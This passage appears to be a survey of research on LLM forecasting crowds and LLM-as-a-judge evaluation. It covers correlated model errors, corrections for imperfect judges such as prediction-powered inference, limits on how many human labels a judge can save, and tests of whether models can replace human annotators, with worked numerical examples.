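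A newer test with more questions had a worse result. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, also without search, about 94 questions from the prediction platform Manifold that had resolved after all the models' training cutoffs. The average of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median had 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. Averaging did not correct the errors when forecasts were confidently wrong in the same direction.

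Douven then used 160 older questions to fit a weight for each model, which lowered the score on the 94 new questions to 0.241. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, though with only 15 models, the rank correlation of 0.48 is just short of statistical significance. The weights had almost no relation to the models' own accuracy.

Much of the improvement may come from hedging. Douven also found a simple formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts and scores 0.243. Its output always stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so it avoids the large penalties that confident models receive. Neither score is much better than 0.25, so neither method predicts individual events well.

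In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 past Metaculus questions. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably memorized barely changed the correlation. By the formula above, averaging the three models' forecasts leaves 85% of the variance, so together they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten people's forecasts would leave 28% of the variance.

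The correlation of 0.77 is the right number for this calculation, but it overstates how much the models share false beliefs. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that always answer 0.5 would have perfectly correlated errors because their forecasts contain no information about the events.

If people rely on the same few models, their errors could become more alike too. Spiro tested this on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did not move significantly towards the models' answers beyond what the outcomes explained. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real influence.

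The formula for blending a model's forecast with the market's extends to a plain average of any number of forecasts:

error of the average forecast = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors average 0.070, and their squared distances from the average forecast of 0.767 average 0.016. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the average forecast's squared error, 0.054. Since squared distances are never negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. It can still be larger than the best member's, which here is 0.01. Adding a model that disagrees with the rest helps only if its errors are not too large, which is why the median of all 274 Metaculus bots did much worse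 than the median of the best ten.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), from Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, tested 101 ways of combining five forecasts per question from five models. It scored them on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, using a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best combination used two forecasts from a model Mantic had fine-tuned and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could substitute for the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from the rest.

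Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the best team of five forecasts never takes them all from one model, but their rules guaranteed this by allowing at most three from any model. A separate test without that limit gives better evidence for mixing models. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. These gains are probably too high, because the best mixes were chosen and scored on the same questions, and the paper gives no margins of error. All the models also received the same research for each question, which makes their forecasts more alike than if each had done its own search.

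### Panels of judges

Model judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch summarize two studies of this. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies, had highly correlated errors. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, panels of the newest models will gain less from averaging than panels of older ones did. However, Verga and colleagues (2024) found that a jury of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias.

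Rao and Callison-Burch then tested current judges on 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human labels. They compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a typed decision model, which writes no text. On the 84 graded items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make errors on different items.

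Some of these errors may come from disputable labels, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several of them had rated. The pattern is weaker but still present across all of Jev's errors. The other judges repeated the wrong answer more often than expected on all seven sets of graded items, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of them.

The median verdict of the judges was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge, because taking a median does not remove errors that the judges share. On a set of essays by English learners, for example, people gave one of the top two grades in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three LLM judges each did so in at most about 4%, so the panel was also stricter than people.

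A panel works much better when its members err in opposite directions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three LLM judges rated the conciseness of legal assessments on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 scored them 0.54 points lower than people did, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.44 points higher, and GPT-5.5 almost the same. The average of the three models was only 0.03 points below the human average.

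### Judges of human-rights cases

The same study, from August 2026, is a difficult test of whether model judges that agree with one another also agree with people. GPT-5.4 received the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and wrote an assessment of each. Raina and colleagues varied the prompt, from minimal guidance to a legal expert's description of the four steps the Court follows. Three senior law students and the three model judges compared the assessments with the Court's own reasoning and scored how comprehensive each step was.

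The judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). But the rank correlation between a judge's scores and the students' average was only 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

They attribute the students' low alpha to scores bunched near the top of the scale and point out that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But bunched scores often fall within one point of each other by chance. If half of all scores were 5, 30% were 4, 15% were 3 and 5% were 2, which is about as spread out as the students' scores, two people picking independently from this mix would be within one point of each other 77% of the time. The students therefore agreed somewhat more than they would by chance,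 but their scores are weak evidence of which steps were better.

The judges correlate weakly with the students partly because the students' scores are noisy. If one student's scores have a reliability of about 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students' scores have in common would then have a correlation of only about 0.48 with their average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two-thirds of that limit, but Claude's 0.16 is still low, at about one-third. More raters per case would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

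Model judges sometimes agree with one another less than people do. In the same study, alpha for conciseness was 0.08 among the model judges and 0.11 among the students. In the grading-scale study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the models also agreed less than the people on MT-Bench. Adjusted for panel size, agreement between single raters comes to about 0.43 for people and 0.22 for models.

The students and the judges ranked the three kinds of prompt in the same order, with the expert's description first and minimal guidance last. Two unrelated rankings of three prompts would match one time in six. All three judges gave this order, but their scores are correlated, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent rankings would be.

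## The statistics of replacing human labels

A company that wants to know how often its model's answers are acceptable could pay people to check 1,000 of them. Or it could have a model judge check 100,000 and pay people to check only a few hundred of those, to learn how the judge errs. Whether this saves any human labels depends on the judge's accuracy and on how the company combines the two sets of verdicts.

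### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge accepts good outputs with probability s and rejects bad ones with probability t. Its accepted outputs include good ones and some bad ones that it let through:

observed rate = s × true rate + (1 − t) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

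In AICET's study of feedback on student programs, the judge accepted about 96% of good outputs (s = 0.96) and rejected about 25% of bad ones (t = 0.25). If such a judge accepts 80% of outputs, the share that are actually good is 0.05/0.21, or about 24%. The judge's acceptance rate rises by only 21 points, from 75% when every output is bad to 96% when every output is good, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by almost five (1/0.21 = 4.8). With 1,000 judged outputs, the observed 80% has a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points, and the corrected 24% has a margin of 12 points.

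Judging more outputs reduces this error, but s and t must come from human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual method, in which people label a calibration set and researchers count how many of the good outputs the judge accepted and how many of the bad ones it rejected. Small mistakes in these figures can greatly change the estimated true rate. If t is really 0.20, an observed rate of 80% implies a true rate of zero, and if t is 0.30, it implies 38%.

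Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged outputs, θ is the true rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people labelled. With 100 labels of each kind and unlimited judge verdicts, the margin on the 24% is about 31 points. If people had labelled 200 random outputs and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 6 points.

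Most of the error in this example comes from t, so labeling a bad output reduces it more than labeling a good one. Lee and colleagues use a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to decide how to divide the labels between the two. But even the best split of 200 labels would only reduce the margin here to about 25 points.

If a judge's s and t are equal and its verdicts are unlimited, the correction can beat labelling outputs directly only if both are at least about 0.85. At 0.90, it wins for true rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

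The correction removed the bias on Chatbot Arena. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained a model's true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human and judge verdicts without estimating s and t. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes it for judges that accept or reject outputs. Researchers average the judge's verdicts on a large set of outputs, counting 1 for accept and 0 for reject. They then take a small random set that humans have labelled, subtract the judge's verdict from the human label for each output, and average the differences. The estimate is the sum of the two averages.

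For example, a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 100 and accept 62, while the judge accepts 74 of the same 100. The average difference is 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12, so the estimated human acceptance rate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. This is lower than the 0.62 from the human labels alone because the judge accepted 74% of the labelled sample but only 70% of the large set, which suggests that the labelled outputs were slightly better than usual.

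The method reduces the number of human labels needed when the differences between the human and judge labels vary less than the human labels themselves. If people and the judge disagree on 20 of the 100 outputs, the variance is 0.186 for the differences and 0.236 for the human labels. The margin of error falls from 9.5 points to 8.5, about the same as 125 human labels would give without a judge.

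With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the labels. For the judge of student feedback, with a true rate of 24%, the variances are 0.265 and 0.181, so using the judge this way would be worse than ignoring it. A refined version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight w:

estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

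A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. In the example with 100 labels, the best weight is 0.62, which gives an estimate of 0.595, about as precise as one from 147 human labels alone. For the judge of student feedback, even the best weight makes an estimate from 100 labels only about as precise as one from 105.

### Judging a new model

Human labels for one model's outputs may be misleading for another's. If the new model differs only in its share of good outputs, and s and t stay the same, the pass-rate correction still works. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that prediction-powered inference does not work in this case, because the average difference between people's labels and the judge's depends on that share.

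But s and t can also change, for instance if a better model makes subtler mistakes. If t falls from 0.25 to 0.15 for a new model whose true rate is 50%, the judge accepts 90.5% of its outputs. Correcting this figure with the old t gives an estimated true rate of 74%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found worse errors in a comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

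| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction, same s and t for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate s and t | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, s + t − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates was much less accurate than leaving them uncorrected, and it put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead by 10 points. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, which may have happened to favour Gemma.

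The mathematics results show that checking the error rates is not enough. The difference in s + t − 1 between the two models was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction produced a clear winner when the models were almost tied.

Fiedler therefore recommends that researchers report s, t and s + t − 1 for each model with confidence intervals, say whether the models shared calibration labels, and state which sources of randomness the intervals cover. When s + t − 1 is low or differs between models, they should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator that uses the judge's error rates, and a version of it that lets those rates vary between kinds of output.

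### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at most double the value of human labels. In that case, 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores are worth at most 200 human labels alone, however many outputs the judge scores.

The theorem assumes that each output is either good or bad, that people label a random sample, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that the estimate must be unbiased without any further knowledge of how the judge errs. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts match the human labels no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are good.

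An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 10 of the answers. The judge saves the most labels when all its mistakes are rejections of right answers, so that it rejects 10 right answers and all 10 wrong ones. Every accepted answer is then right, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Without a judge, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the only uncertainty left is about the 20% of answers it rejected, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each human label used with the judge is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without it.

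If the model is right with probability b, the variance without a judge is b(1 − b). Dorner and colleagues' proof implies that a judge that errs at least as often as the model leaves a variance of at least (1 − b)/2. Such a judge therefore reduces the variance by a factor of at most 2b, which approaches 2 as b approaches 1.

The gain is much smaller if the model gets right every question that the judge would get right. On questions with two possible answers, if the judge accepts the model's answer only when it matches the judge's own, adding the judge's verdicts makes 100 human labels worth at most 112.5. Raw verdicts would also rank several such models in reverse order, because the judge marks as wrong each extra question that a better model gets right.

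A judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time can still give an average score up to 15 points too high or too low, and the error can differ between models.

In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, the gain was usually well below 2 on the MMLU exam. It exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the gain stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

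The limit does not apply when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. A cheap judge can still save many labels when evaluating weaker models, which companies often use to reduce costs.

### The alternative annotator test

The methods so far keep some human labels in every evaluation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human labeller. The test needs at least three human labellers and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

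The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item that person labelled, it compares how well the model's label and the person's label match the other people's labels. It then calculates the share of items on which the model matched at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matched at least as well as the model, so ties count towards both.

The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human labels. The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model with a share of 0.75 can therefore beat an expert with a share of 0.85, given enough items. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple tests.

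Calderon and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3 using prompts without worked examples. Llama and Mistral could not do the two image tasks.

| Task | Human labellers | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings from restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | All six |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | All except Mistral |
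| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained | All except Mistral |
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | Gemini Pro, GPT-4o |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 trained | Gemini Pro, GPT-4o-mini |
| Descriptions of tangram puzzles (images) | 50 crowd workers | Gemini Flash |
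| MT-Bench comparisons | 3 experts | None |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | None |

Results could also differ within a task. On skin lesions, all four models passed on colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let Gemini Pro and GPT-4o-mini pass on summaries.

Failing the test does not prove that a model is worse than a person. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the other human labels at least as well as the person did in 77% of cases. But each item had only about two human labels, so the test usually compared both with a single other label, which is a noisy standard.

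### When different people label different items

The test by Calderon and colleagues requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%.

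If three people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56 and still pass. Because only one label in three changes, that drop corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.54 between the model and a person. Passing therefore supports replacing one member of a panel, but it does not show that a single model verdict is as good as the majority verdict of three people.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With each model's best prompt for each dataset, they passed in 95 (47%). Some of that increase may be luck, because each model had up to five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion, hate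 speech or loneliness.

One image dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is much less informative when people barely agree, because it allows a larger increase in disagreement when people already disagree a lot. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by matching the majority and ignoring a minority with different views, so they suggest testing each group separately when those views matter.

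### Passing doubtful cases to people

If a judge reports its confidence, it can decide the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., cited in Rao and Callison-Burch) uses a labelled calibration set to choose a confidence threshold that keeps agreement with people above a chosen level.

Suppose people label 200 outputs, and the judge's confidence is above a given threshold on 120 of them. The judge agrees with people on 114 of those 120, or 95%. With so few cases, the true agreement could plausibly be as low as 90%, so 90% is a safer figure to promise. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs a larger safety margin, because the best result is partly luck. The promised figure may also not hold for a new model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

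Leaving out the doubtful cases can distort a pass rate. If 54 of 60 clear outputs are good but only 16 of 40 doubtful ones are, the true rate is 70%, while the clear cases alone give 90%. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain can bias evaluations in this way. Even if people label every doubtful case, the judge's confident mistakes remain. People should therefore also label a random sample of the confident verdicts, which prediction-powered inference can use to correct for errors in the rest.

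A stronger model is a cheaper backup than a person, but it adds little accuracy if it makes the same mistakes as the model it backs up. Rao and Callison-Burch passed uncertain verdicts from two typed decision models to LLM judges that cost 16 to 357 times as much. The combination mainly lowered cost. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct labels, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

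One person may not be enough to settle a doubtful case either. On the six sets of graded items with several raters, a single rater matched the rounded average of the others only 51% to 73% of the time. Getting a reliable label for such items takes several people, which makes each doubtful case more expensive.
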